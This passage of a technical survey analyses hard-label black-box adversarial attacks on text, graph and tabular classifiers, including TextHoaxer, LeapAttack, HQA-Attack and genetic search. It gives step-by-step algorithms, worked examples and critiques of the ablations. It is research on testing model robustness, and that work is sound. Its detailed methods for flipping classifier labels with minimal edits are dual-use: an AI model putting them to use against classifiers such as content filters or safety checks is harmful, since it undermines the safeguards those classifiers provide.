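A 20-word text with 50 options for each word has 50²⁰ (about 9.5 × 10³³) possible versions. If the attacker may change at most four words, about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ remain. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) call the exact search over such combinations computationally intractable in general in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*.

The size of the search space alone does not explain the difficulty. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images at 256 levels per value, yet HopSkipJump attacks an image successfully with a few thousand queries. It succeeds because the boundary is nearly flat, so the labels of many neighbouring images are related and one batch of probes gives information about all of them. The labels of different word combinations need not be related in this way.

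Attacks that use scores can avoid testing most combinations of replacements. Yang and colleagues' Greedy Attack masks each word in turn, ranks the words by how much masking them lowers the probability of the original label, and then chooses replacements for the top words one at a time. Changing five words in a 326-word film review, with a dictionary of 500 replacements, takes 2,826 evaluations. Trying every combination at five fixed positions would take about 3 × 10¹³. With labels alone, nearly all the words would tie in the ranking, because masking one word usually doesn't change the label.

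### What the hardness result proves

Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best discrete attack is NP-hard, where the best attack is the one that maximizes the classifier's output for a target label while replacing at most a given number of words. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the text unless P = NP.

The proof recasts subset sum, a problem known to be hard, as the problem of finding the best attack. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target, for example whether some of 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. In the attack version of this example, a text has three words with embeddings 3, 5 and 8, and every replacement word has the embedding 0. The classifier adds up the embeddings, and its output is highest when the sum is 11. The best attack keeps the words for 3 and 8 and replaces the word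 for 5. An algorithm that could always find the best attack quickly could therefore solve subset sum quickly.

The printed proof has a sign error and maximises the squared distance between the sum and the target instead of minimising it. The corrected proof shows hardness for a concave output, but the paper claims hardness even for some convex outputs. That claim is also true, but proving it requires a different argument, such as one based on maximum cut, another NP-hard problem. Maximum cut amounts to choosing +1 or −1 for each of many items to maximise a convex quadratic function, and each choice can represent a choice between two words.

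The result concerns the worst case over all possible classifiers, and ordinary sentiment classifiers may be much easier to attack. It also requires the permitted number of changes to grow with the length of the text. If that number stays fixed at two, for example, an attacker can try every pair of changes in polynomial time. Because the result is about computation, not queries, it applies even to an attacker with full access to the model.

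NP-hardness applies to images as well as text. The same construction works with binarised pixels, which also have two options each, yet HopSkipJump did well against the binarised random forest. In practice, an attack's success depends on whether the particular classifier has some structure that the attack can use.

Lei and colleagues study one such structure, submodularity. A function of the set of changed words is submodular if adding a word to the set never helps more when other words have already changed. An attack that repeatedly makes the best single change then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible gain in the output. They prove that two simplified text networks have this property. One is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows and nonnegative final weights, provided that the attack considers only replacements that raise the network's internal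 values. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function.

These guarantees apply to the classifier's scores, not its labels. In the restaurant example, each replacement raises S by 1.5 whether or not the other word has changed, so the score is submodular. The change to "fine" does not flip the label by itself, but it does once "polite" is in place. The change therefore helps more after the other one, which submodularity does not allow.

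## How TextHoaxer and graph attacks optimise a continuous stand-in

Because two texts or graphs may have no valid input halfway between them, an attacker can optimise a list of real numbers in place of the text or graph. Before each query, the attack converts the numbers into a valid input, such as a text made of permitted words. It then uses the label to adjust the numbers, and repeats. This lets the attack use methods like OPT's while sending the classifier only valid inputs. However, changing the numbers may not change the converted input.

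### How TextHoaxer turns numbers into words

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao et al., 2022) applied this idea to text classifiers. For the i-th word of the original text x*, the attack stores a vector pᵢ of m numbers, equal to the replacement word's embedding minus the original word's embedding eᵢ. For a text of n words, these vectors form an n × m matrix P.

The attack first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, which gives the initial P. Each iteration then tests a random variation of P:

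1. Draw a matrix U of Gaussian random numbers and compute V = P + βU, with β = 0.5.
2. For each word, find the member of its synonym set (which includes the original word) whose embedding is nearest to eᵢ + vᵢ, where vᵢ is the word's row of V.
3. Starting from x*, insert these replacements one at a time, beginning with the word whose vᵢ is longest. Query the label after each replacement and stop as soon as it changes.

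Call the resulting adversarial text x_V, and the current adversarial text x′. TextHoaxer minimises

−λ₁ sim(x*, x′) + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|,

subject to x′ staying adversarial. The first term rewards semantic similarity. The second keeps each replacement close to the original word in the embedding space. The third is meant to limit the number of changed words. It uses the magnitudes γᵢ that result from writing each pᵢ as γᵢρᵢ, where ρᵢ is a direction. The weights are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1.

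The attack updates directions and magnitudes in turn. With the magnitudes fixed, it estimates the gradient of the first term and moves each pᵢ:

ĝᵢ = −[sim(x*, x_V) − sim(x*, x′)]/β · uᵢ

pᵢ ← pᵢ − η₁(ĝᵢ + 2λ₂pᵢ), with η₁ = 0.3.

The attack divides the new pᵢ by γᵢ to get the new ρᵢ. It then fixes the directions and adjusts each γᵢ using the change in similarity caused by removing word i from the adversarial text.

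The magnitude update also includes a sparsity term, but the published formula is unlikely to remove many words from the perturbation. It pulls γᵢ towards zero only while |γᵢ| is above 0.1. Every γᵢ starts at 0.3, so this term alone would shrink it only towards 0.1. Soft thresholding, the standard method that the formula resembles, by contrast sets small values to exactly zero. TextHoaxer's low perturbation rates therefore probably come more from step 3, which stops replacing words at the first label change.

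### Similarity in place of boundary distance

Ye and colleagues describe the direction update as similar to OPT's. The two methods correspond as follows:

| | OPT | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | direction θ | matrix P |
| Path from x* | points along a ray | texts with more and more words replaced |
| End of the path | first adversarial point | first adversarial text |
| Value compared | boundary distance g(θ) | negative similarity to x* |
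| Random changes per estimate | 20 | 1 |

TextHoaxer's finite difference thus measures how much the similarity at the first label change differs between two paths. The classifier's labels determine only where each path ends. The attacker computes the similarity with a sentence encoder, so the estimate contains no information about the classifier's scores. If x_V is more similar to the original than x′ is, the estimate is the same whether x_V is barely adversarial or far inside the wrong class.

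The estimate also doesn't show which replacement changed the similarity, because the formula multiplies every uᵢ by the same number, even for words that step 3 never reached. For a text of 20 words with 300 numbers each, P has 6,000 entries. With that many entries, an estimate from one random change would typically have a cosine of only about 0.013 with the gradient, even if similarity changed smoothly with P.

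### Two perturbations, one word

Similarity does not change smoothly with P, as a two-dimensional example shows. In "The food was great", let "great" have the embedding (0, 0), and let its two synonyms, "fine" and "decent", have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose replacing "great" with either synonym changes the label.

If p = (0.9, 0.2), the nearest word is "fine". Adding 0.5 times u = (−0.4, 0.6) gives (0.7, 0.5), which is 0.58 from "fine" and 0.86 from each of the other words. Both vectors convert to "The food was fine", so the difference in similarity is zero and so is ĝ. Only the second term of the objective then changes p, multiplying it by 0.94. After ten such updates, p is nearer to "great" than to "fine", so it converts back to the original text.

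A larger change, u = (−1.4, 1.2), gives (0.2, 0.8), which converts to "decent". If the text with "decent" has a similarity of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for "fine", the update moves p to about (0.76, 0.26). That is closer to "decent" but still converts to "fine". After this query, though, an attacker already knows that "decent" changes the label and is the better replacement, and could keep it without using a gradient estimate.

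The random changes have to be large to have any effect. Suppose an unchanged word has one synonym at distance r, and the entries of U have variance 1 (Ye and colleagues don't state the variance). The word changes only if the noise moves it more than halfway to the synonym, which happens when a standard normal number exceeds r/(2β). For r = 0.5, the chance is 31% with β = 0.5, 0.6% with β = 0.1, and about 3 in 10 million with β = 0.05. TextHoaxer therefore can't use the small steps needed for a finite difference to approximate a slope.

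Noise of this size would also make the order of replacement close to random. With 300 numbers per word, each row of βU has a typical length of 8.7, so a word whose pᵢ has length 1 would come before a given unchanged word only about 55% of the time.

### What the TextHoaxer experiments leave open

Ye and colleagues did not test the attack without each of the three terms, or with a random direction in place of the estimated one. Their experiments therefore do not show how much the gradient estimate helps beyond trying many random texts.

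Random replacements change the label before the optimisation begins. All six attacks in the comparison started from the same replacements, which alone reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model trained here to classify short film reviews, to 1.0%. The attacks differed only in how much they improved the altered texts afterwards. With 1,000 queries, TextHoaxer's texts had an average similarity to the originals of 67.3%, compared with 62.5% for HLBB, a label-only genetic search.

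The closest thing to an ablation is a test on longer film reviews with budgets of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries. As the budget grew, TextHoaxer's similarity rose and its perturbation rate tended to fall, and both were better than HLBB's at every budget. The results show that extra queries help, but not which part of the attack accounts for the improvement.

In a separate test, readers ranked the six attacks' versions of 20 texts by similarity to the original. TextHoaxer and HLBB tied for first with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack had 3.67. Random ranking would give each attack an average of about 3.5, so readers barely distinguished the attacks. This test is still stronger evidence of quality than the encoder's scores, because TextHoaxer optimises those scores directly.

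### Edges as numbers between 0 and 1

A year earlier, *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used a continuous stand-in for graphs. It attacks networks that assign one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The attacker adds or removes edges and tries to change as few as possible.

The attack stores a vector θ with one entry for each pair of nodes. To convert θ into a graph, it scales the vector to length 1 and multiplies it by a number λ. For every pair whose entry is then at least 0.5, it removes the edge if there is one and adds an edge if there isn't. As in OPT, g(θ) is the smallest λ at which the label changes, and the attack finds it by binary search.

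Mu and colleagues do not minimise g itself, because two directions with the same g can change different numbers of edges. They minimise

p(θ) = Σ clip(g(θ)θᵢ − 0.5),

where clip replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. This is the total amount by which the changed entries exceed the threshold.

Suppose changing pair 1 changes the label and changing pair 2 has no effect. Along θ = (0.6, 0.8), pair 2 reaches the threshold first, and the label changes when the entries are (0.5, 0.667). The graph then has two changes, one of them unnecessary, and p is 0.167. Along (0.7, 0.714), the label changes at (0.5, 0.51) and p is 0.01. Following the slope of p downward leads to directions such as (0.8, 0.6), where the label changes at (0.5, 0.375), p is zero and only the necessary change remains.

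To estimate that slope, the attack adapts Sign-OPT's one-query test. For a slightly different direction, it calculates the λ at which p would equal its old value and queries the graph at that point. If the label has changed, p has fallen. The attack repeats this test for 100 random directions, multiplies each by the resulting sign, and averages them.

In the example, changing θ from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.61, 0.8) gives a query with entries of about (0.505, 0.662), and the label changes. Changing it to (0.59, 0.8) gives (0.492, 0.667), and the label stays the same. A shift of only 0.01 still has an effect after thresholding because the attack adjusts λ until the decisive entry is almost exactly at the threshold. TextHoaxer makes no such adjustment and converts P + βU at full length, wherever that lies between the available words.

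### A smooth objective that miscounts edges

The disadvantage of p is that it does not count edges. If all entries reach 0.5 together, p is zero however many edges change. Mu and colleagues' own illustration compares one direction with entries (0.61, 0.35), which changes one edge, and another with entries (0.5, 0.5), which changes two. On these numbers, p is 0.11 for the single change and 0 for the double one, so the attack would prefer the worse result. (The first pair of entries could not arise from an exact search, which would stop as soon as the larger entry reached 0.5.)

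The convergence theorem for the attack assumes that the gradient of p changes smoothly, which is not true in the two-pair example. There, p equals 0.5θ₂/θ₁ − 0.5 when θ₂ is larger than θ₁ and zero otherwise, so its gradient jumps at θ₁ = θ₂, where the unnecessary edge drops out. Even where the assumption holds, the bound has the same weakness as Sign-OPT's. For a graph with 13 nodes and 100 random directions, the part that does not shrink over time is about 12, ignoring constants, whereas Mu and colleagues measured gradients with a length of about 0.1 on five graphs, including one of this size.

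The experimental results are more encouraging. The attack starts with a random search that divides the graph into clusters of closely connected nodes. It tries changes within clusters first, then between them, and finally anywhere. The next table gives results against a graph isomorphism network, a standard graph classifier, with the number of changed edges averaged over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Edges per graph | Changed after random search | Changed at the end | Success at the end | Queries |
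|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL (objects in images) | 54.2 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 92% | 1,622 |
| IMDB (social networks) | 96.5 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 82% | 1,800 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 32.3 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 89% | 1,822 |

The random search took 175 to 437 of these queries and already succeeded on 89%, 79% and 88% of graphs. As with TextHoaxer, the optimisation mostly improves attacks that have already succeeded. It roughly halved the number of changes on COIL and reduced it by 43% on NCI1, but only 6% on IMDB. Without the one-query test, the attack needed 9,859 to 12,943 queries for almost the same results.

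The success rates depend on a generous limit, as Mu and colleagues let the attack change up to 20% of all pairs of nodes, including pairs with no edge between them. For an average NCI1 molecule, which has only 32 edges, that allows about 86 changes. The attack also doesn't enforce chemical rules, so a molecule with seven altered bonds may be chemically impossible.

### Gradients and searches on graphs since 2021

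Few later graph attacks rely only on the model's predicted label. For example, the 2022 paper *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* uses the model's scores and leaves hard-label attacks to future work. Other studies show how well a continuous stand-in works when the attacker knows much more.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) compared a genetic search over real edge changes with PRBCD, a leading attack that follows exact gradients of continuous edge values. In attacks on single nodes of a citation network, PRBCD did better when one change was enough, but the genetic search did better from two changes onwards. With up to ten changes, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and the genetic search on two. More accurate gradient estimates would not fix this, because even an exact gradient describes the effect of each edge separately, and two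 edges changed together can have the opposite effect.

The genetic search needs a graded objective too. When attacking many nodes at once, Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the model's accuracy, which requires only labels. Each query returns a label for every node, so accuracy can fall in small steps. For a single node, accuracy is either 0 or 1, which they note makes genetic search practically equivalent to random search. Their attacks on single nodes therefore use scores.

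Another way to preserve small changes in the continuous values is to convert them to discrete ones by random sampling instead of a threshold. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) treats each continuous value as the probability of changing an edge and draws the final graph at random. Suppose a label changes only if two edges both change, each with probability 0.3. The chance of a label change is 9%, and raising one probability to 0.4 increases it to 12%. With a threshold of 0.5, the same increase would have no effect. But this attack has full access to the model. An attacker who sees only labels would have to estimate these chances from repeated queries, and would need well over a thousand to reliably tell 9% from 12%.

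### Categories without an order

An edge has only two states, so a larger entry in θ always brings the pair of nodes closer to changing. Tables of data, such as credit applications, often mix numbers with categories. Categories such as occupations or colours have no natural order, so treating them as numbers can make a direction meaningless.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that HopSkipJump, run without any conversion, produced values as high as 247,739 for the categorical feature "State", which has no such category. A constrained version produced valid categories and took little extra time. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) describes a similar fix that moves each feature to its closest valid value during HopSkipJump's binary search.

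This makes the queries valid, but which value is "closest" may depend on an arbitrary numbering. If red is 0, green is 1 and blue is 2, the midpoint between red and blue converts to green. Numbering the colours differently would put another colour in the middle and change the path of the binary search, and the model's labels provide no basis for preferring either path.

Some attacks on differentiable models give each category its own coordinate instead of numbering the categories, so no category lies between two others. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) optimises over mixtures such as 70% red and 30% blue. A label-only attacker cannot query a mixture, so it must still convert each one to a single category.

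Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, instead order categories by SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Their label-only attack finds a row of data with a different label, runs a binary search between that row and the original, and then moves individual features back towards their original values. When a step falls between two categories, the attack chooses the nearest one in the SHAP order.

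However, the order uses only the absolute size of each contribution, so a category that raises a score by 0.4 and one that lowers it by 0.4 get the same position. Neighbouring categories may therefore lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates between 95% and 100% within ten iterations, for eight models on five datasets. They count iterations instead of queries, and calculating SHAP values usually takes many model evaluations. In two of the datasets where every attack succeeded, finished games of noughts and crosses and weights on a balance, the features determine the correct label. Changing a square on the board can change who has won, so the model's new label may be correct for some of the altered inputs counted as successes.

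## How LeapAttack estimates a gradient from word substitutions

LeapAttack, the 2022 text attack by Ye and colleagues, represents each word change as the difference between two embeddings, as TextHoaxer does. But it takes its probes from real synonyms, so it doesn't need to convert random numbers into words before each query. It then uses HopSkipJump's formula for images to combine the labels.

### Matching the steps

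The attack first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. From then on it keeps one adversarial text and tries to improve it for up to 100 iterations, each with three steps:

1. Put each original word back on its own and query the label. If the text stays adversarial, compute its semantic similarity to x*. Then restore these words together, one at a time, starting with the one that gave the highest similarity, and stop just before the original label returns.
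2. For each word that is still changed, draw k synonyms from the original word's synonym set, which has 50 members. Try each one in place of the current replacement, and record the label φ_l and the embedding difference d_l between the synonym and the current replacement. The standard setting is k = 5.
3. Combine the labels and differences into an estimate g for that word. Choose the synonym whose difference from the current replacement has the highest cosine with g.

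To build the next text, the attack starts again from x* and inserts the chosen words until the label changes. After the last iteration, it returns the adversarial text most similar to x*.

| | HopSkipJump | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the boundary | binary search towards x* | restore original words |
| Probe directions | random vectors u | differences d between real synonyms |
| Estimate | labels times u, averaged | labels times d, averaged for each word |
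| Move | add a step along the estimate | choose the synonym with the highest cosine |

Restoring words leaves a text at least one word from the boundary, which is 5% of a 20-word review.

The restoring step can also stop too early. Suppose the attack has changed words A, B and C, and could restore any one of them alone. Restoring A and B together brings back the original label, but restoring A and C does not. If similarity ranks the words in the order A, B, C, LeapAttack restores A, fails at B and never tries C. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalculates the order after every restoration and tries the remaining words when one fails. In the paper's experiments, adding this rule to LeapAttack raised its similarity by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points on five datasets.

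The first iteration takes many queries on long texts. A Yelp review has about 150 words, and the random start changes roughly 39% of them, so testing each changed word once takes nearly 60 queries before gradient estimation begins. This probably contributes to LeapAttack's slow start in the tests in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), where its perturbation rate against BERT on Yelp was 23.0% with 200 queries and 12.6% with 600.

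### The estimate in two dimensions

For each changed word, the estimate is

g = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (φ_l − m) d_l,

where m is the mean of the k labels. This is HopSkipJump's estimate after subtracting the mean label, with d_l in place of a random direction.

Suppose the attack samples three synonyms, so m = 1/3:

| d | φ | φ − m | (φ − m)d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 2/3 | (2/3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −4/3 | (0, −4/3) |
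| (1, 1) | +1 | 2/3 | (2/3, 2/3) |

The last column adds up to (4/3, −2/3), and dividing by k − 1 = 2 gives g = (2/3, −1/3). Among the tested synonyms, (1, 0) has the highest cosine with g, at 0.89. An untested word at (1, −1) would have a cosine of 0.95, so if the synonym set contains one, LeapAttack chooses it even though its label is unknown.

Rearranging the formula makes the estimate easier to interpret. If k₊ of the sampled synonyms keep the text adversarial and k₋ do not, then

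g = [2k₊k₋ / (k(k − 1))] · (d̄₊ − d̄₋),

where d̄₊ and d̄₋ are the average differences in the two groups. In the example, the averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the factor is 2/3. The estimate therefore points from the average synonym that failed to the average synonym that worked. The embedding of the current replacement cancels out of g and matters only when the attack compares cosines. In a follow-up attack, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PAT*, model adversarial and non-adversarial prototypes explicitly and use them to select replacements.

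### How a more adversarial word can help

The estimate is meant to point away from the decision boundary, towards words that make the text more strongly adversarial. It contains no information about similarity. As in HopSkipJump, similarity improves when the attack next moves back towards x*.

In the earlier restaurant example, the classifier returned "positive" when the word weights added up to more than 1.5. "Great" and "friendly" had weight 2, while "fine" and "polite" had weight 0.5. With "fine" and "polite" in the text, the total is 1. The attack can't restore either original word, because that would raise the total to 2.5 and make the classifier return "positive" again. If "passable", with weight −1, is also a permitted replacement for "great", the attack can switch from "fine" to "passable", which lowers the total to −0.5. It can then restore "friendly", because this raises the total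 only to 1.

The text now has one changed word instead of two, but "passable" is further from "great" in meaning than "fine" is, so the overall similarity may rise or fall. Once only one changed word is left, a stronger replacement cannot allow another word to be restored, and the similarity improves only if the new synonym is a better match for the original word.

### When all the labels agree

If all k labels are the same, every weight φ_l − m is zero, so g is also zero. LeapAttack then keeps the current word, but it has already used k queries on it.

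HopSkipJump's formula has the same weakness when all its probes get the same label, but this almost never happens. Even if each probe has only a 16% chance of crossing the boundary, the chance that all 100 get the same label is about 3 in 100 million. Agreement is much more likely with a few synonyms. If each synonym has an 80% chance of keeping the text adversarial, all the labels agree about 52% of the time with three synonyms, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

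Five labels of +1 help the attacker, who could switch to whichever of the five synonyms is closest in meaning to the original word. The estimate doesn't use this information, because it depends only on the contrast between successes and failures.

### Why HopSkipJump's proof does not apply

Dividing by k − 1 makes the formula an unbiased estimate of the covariance between the label and the embedding, which measures how the two vary together across the synonym set. Ye and colleagues, citing HopSkipJump, instead call it an unbiased estimate of the gradient. For images, the covariance points along the gradient under the conditions that Chen and colleagues assumed, but word substitutions are too few, too uneven and too large to meet those conditions.

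Testing all 50 synonyms would still leave the error caused by their uneven arrangement, which can be serious even when the boundary is flat. Suppose a synonym keeps the text adversarial whenever the first coordinate of its difference is above −0.5. The attack samples synonyms with differences (1, −1), which gets +1, and (−1, 3) and (−1, −9), which both get −1. The true gradient direction is (1, 0), but the estimate is (4/3, 4/3). The estimate's cosine is 0 with (1, −1) and 0.45 with (−1, 3). Unless another synonym has a higher cosine, LeapAttack chooses the one at (−1, 3), which it has already found does not keep the text adversarial.

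LeapAttack cannot halve a failed step as HopSkipJump does, and Ye and colleagues describe no fallback for when all the chosen words together fail to change the original label. In that case, HQA-Attack restores words from the previous adversarial text until the label changes.

It is also unclear which function the gradient would belong to. LeapAttack takes its word vectors from a separate embedding, while a classifier such as BERT uses its own, so changing LeapAttack's vectors slightly would not affect the classifier's scores. A smooth function fitted to the scores of the 50 synonyms would have a gradient, but that gradient may not predict anything about an untested word. With 300 numbers per embedding, a linear function can generally fit any 50 scores exactly, even random ones.

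Recent papers describe LeapAttack differently. Guo and colleagues list it as gradient-based, while *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026), which still uses it as a baseline, more accurately refers to "gradient-like directions".

### What the ablations measured

Ye and colleagues tested two reduced versions of LeapAttack on WordCNN, a convolutional text classifier. One skips the restoring step. The other keeps it but replaces the estimate with a random choice of synonym. The table gives the average semantic similarity to the original texts, in percent:

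| Dataset | Random start | Without restoring | Without gradient | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 18.0 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| AG (news) | 30.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 78.9 |
| Yahoo (questions and answers) | 27.5 | 68.4 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 17.3 | 59.4 | 78.3 | 86.2 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 34.2 | 69.1 | 89.1 | 92.9 |

The gradient estimate and the restoring step both help on every dataset. But without the estimate, the attack still achieves 83% to 94% of its full improvement over the random start. On IMDB, removing the estimate worsens the result by 3.8 points, compared with 23.8 points for removing the restoring step.

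On IMDB, the perturbation rate was 13.6% without the step that restores original words and 2.9% with it. Ye and colleagues attribute the worse results without this step to inaccurate gradients, since the estimate is meant for texts near the decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that restoring an original word usually raises the similarity by itself, and a long review has many words to restore. The ablation cannot separate this direct benefit from any improvement in the gradient estimate.

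The other ablation, which chooses a synonym at random, has a similar problem. It discards both the embedding directions and the labels of the sampled synonyms, so the loss of 3.8 to 8.4 points could come from discarding either.

A later rerun casts some doubt on the size of the gradient's benefit. With a limit of 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues measured a similarity of 63.2% for the full attack on MR against WordCNN, much closer to the original paper's 62.2% without the gradient than to its 68.6% for the full attack. The same was true on the other four datasets. The query limit may explain the gap on longer texts, but it is a less likely explanation on MR, where LeapAttack originally reached 68.0% against BERT after 750 queries but only 61.6% in the rerun. A difference in how the papers measured similarity is also unlikely to be the cause, because TextHoaxer scored 67.3% against BERT on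 MR in both.

### More samples, same result

Ye and colleagues also varied k in attacks on WordLSTM, a recurrent text classifier. Raising k from 3 to 10 changed the similarity by at most 0.8 percentage points on the five datasets. It rose from 67.9% to 68.7% on MR and fell from 71.8% to 71.3% on AG. The perturbation rate rose slightly on all five.

LeapAttack concludes that its estimate is reasonably designed. If that is right, a few samples are enough because the estimate only has to rank 50 words and later iterations can correct its mistakes. HopSkipJump was also insensitive to its batch size, although that test held the total number of queries fixed.

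The same result would follow if LeapAttack worked mainly by finding synonyms that keep the text adversarial and switching to one of them. Suppose the synonyms' embeddings have a shared part and individual parts that are all perpendicular and equally long. The shared part cancels out of every difference. Each synonym that passed its test then has the same positive cosine with g, each one that failed has a negative cosine, and every untested one has a cosine of zero. LeapAttack would pick one of the words that had passed, and g would add no information beyond the labels. Real synonyms are not arranged this neatly, but a handful of unrelated differences in 300 dimensions would come close. Extra samples would then help little once the attack had found one word that worked and one that didn't.

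An ablation of HQA-Attack supports this second reading. Liu and colleagues removed the part of their attack that searches for better synonyms and replaced it with a random choice among synonyms that keep the text adversarial. The next table compares this version with LeapAttack, again by similarity against WordCNN with 1,000 queries:

| | MR | AG | Yahoo | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeapAttack | 63.2 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 80.1 | 89.7 |
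| LeapAttack with HQA-Attack's restoring | 65.3 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 81.5 | 90.8 |
| HQA-Attack with random working synonyms | 74.2 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 92.2 |

The random choice did better on every dataset, even after LeapAttack was given the same restoring rule. The attacks also differ in other ways, such as how they return to earlier texts when progress stops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient estimate. But it shows that an attack can reach higher similarity than LeapAttack by checking words without estimating a direction.

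In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) had already found that approximate gradients didn't improve a zeroth-order text attack under strict constraints on replacements, but helped slightly when looser constraints left more words to search. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful comparisons, so their result is only weak evidence against gradient estimates for text in general.

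The evidence so far favours the selection rule, but a direct test would be simple. It would keep the starting texts, the restoring step and the query limit the same, and vary only how the attack uses k labels to choose a new word. One version would use g unchanged. Another would shuffle the embeddings among each word's synonyms, then use the shuffled vectors both to compute g and to compare cosines. Words that passed their test would still tend to score well, but g could no longer predict anything about untested words. A third version would choose at random among the words that passed. If the original attack beat both alternatives, the embedding directions would be contributing information that the labels alone do not provide. Researchers could also compare how often untested words keep the text adversarial when chosen by g and when chosen at random.

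## Text attacks that use the label only as a test

LeapAttack may succeed mostly because it finds synonyms that keep a text adversarial. If so, an attacker could leave out the gradient estimate and use each label only to accept or reject a text. Several attacks work roughly this way and choose among the accepted texts using measures that need no queries, such as semantic similarity to x* or the number of changed words.

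### Genetic search

Later papers often use as a baseline the genetic search, known as HLBB or HLGA, of Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. Like LeapAttack, it starts from random synonyms and then restores original words. From the resulting text it builds a group of up to 30 adversarial texts, which it improves in repeated rounds:

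1. **Select.** Pick two texts from the group, favouring those most similar to x*.
2. **Cross.** Build new texts by taking each word at random from one of the two. Discard new texts that get the original label or are less similar to x* than the best text so far.
3. **Mutate.** In each new text, pick a changed word at random and restore the original if the text stays adversarial. Otherwise try every synonym, and keep the adversarial version most similar to x*.

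Crossing can combine good replacements from different texts. But mutating one word can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for its synonyms. Mutating one word in each of 30 texts can therefore take 1,530 queries, so an attack limited to 1,000 may not finish a single round.

Maheshwary and colleagues tested the parts separately and together against BERT. On long film reviews, the random start had a similarity of 0.60. Restoring words alone raised it to 0.80, the genetic search alone to 0.81, and both together to 0.89. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs averaging eight words, the corresponding figures were 0.22, 0.26, 0.37 and 0.45. Restoring words helps less on SNLI because a short text has few unnecessary changes to undo.

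### Learning which words matter

The genetic search uses each label to accept or reject a text, then discards it. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses past labels to estimate which words matter. It makes these estimates on adversarial texts near the decision boundary, where many replacements bring the original label back.

TextHacker keeps a weight for every permitted word at every position, starting at zero. Suppose an adversarial restaurant review contains "fine" in place of "great", and the attack tries "decent" instead. It updates the weights as follows:

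| Result | "decent" | "fine" | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stays adversarial | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Original label returns | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

A high total means that changes at that position tend to undo the attack, so TextHacker is more likely to alter positions with low totals. If two changed words have totals of −0.5 and +0.5, it picks the first with 62% probability. It then either restores the original word or tries another permitted word, favouring words with high weights, and keeps the result if the text is still adversarial. It can alter up to five words at once, and then credits or blames them all equally.

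Like the genetic search, TextHacker combines pairs of texts, but it keeps only four at a time. With 2,000 queries on long film reviews, the full attack changed 3.4% of the words, compared with 6.2% without the weights. A text attack can therefore use labels to guide its search without using the geometry of word embeddings.

### A direction from a similarity model

HQA-Attack computes a direction in the embedding space, but not from the victim's labels. After restoring as many original words as it can, it takes the remaining changed words one at a time:

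1. Query five random synonyms, and keep the one that gives the most similar adversarial text. Liu and colleagues call this the transition word.
2. Put five synonyms of the transition word into the text, and compute each version's similarity to x* without querying the victim.
3. Average the embedding differences between these synonyms and the transition word, weighting each by the change in similarity.
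4. Choose the permitted word that best matches this direction and keeps the text adversarial.

Suppose the transition word has the embedding (0, 0) and gives a similarity of 0.70. One synonym at (1, 0) gives 0.80, and another at (0, 1) gives 0.65. The changes are +0.10 and −0.05, and dividing each by their total size, 0.15, gives weights of 2/3 and −1/3. The resulting direction is (2/3, −1/3), the same as in the LeapAttack example, but here it points towards words that make the text more similar to the original rather than words that are more likely to keep it adversarial.

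Estimating the direction requires no queries, but steps 1 and 4 use them, and step 4 may have to test many of the 50 synonyms. It is unclear why the attack needs a direction. An attacker could compute the similarity for all 50 synonyms without any queries, then test them in order, starting with the most similar. Estimating a direction from five synonyms avoids about 45 runs of the sentence encoder, which reduces computing time but not the number of queries.

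An earlier attack from the same group, *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), came close to this simpler method. It tested a few synonyms to find one that worked, then tried others near it in order of their similarity to the original word. On AG News with BERT, SSPAttack reached a similarity of 73.4%, close to the 73.8% that HQA-Attack reached with 1,000 queries. SSPAttack probably had a larger query budget, since the genetic search scored 68.7% in the same table as SSPAttack but only 60.5% when limited to 1,000 queries.

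The version of HQA-Attack with random working synonyms, which had already beaten LeapAttack, scored only 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points below the full attack. This also suggests that the direction contributes modestly. Leaving out the restoring step lowered the score by 0.7 points on short film reviews and 20.2 points on long ones.

### Screening texts before the query

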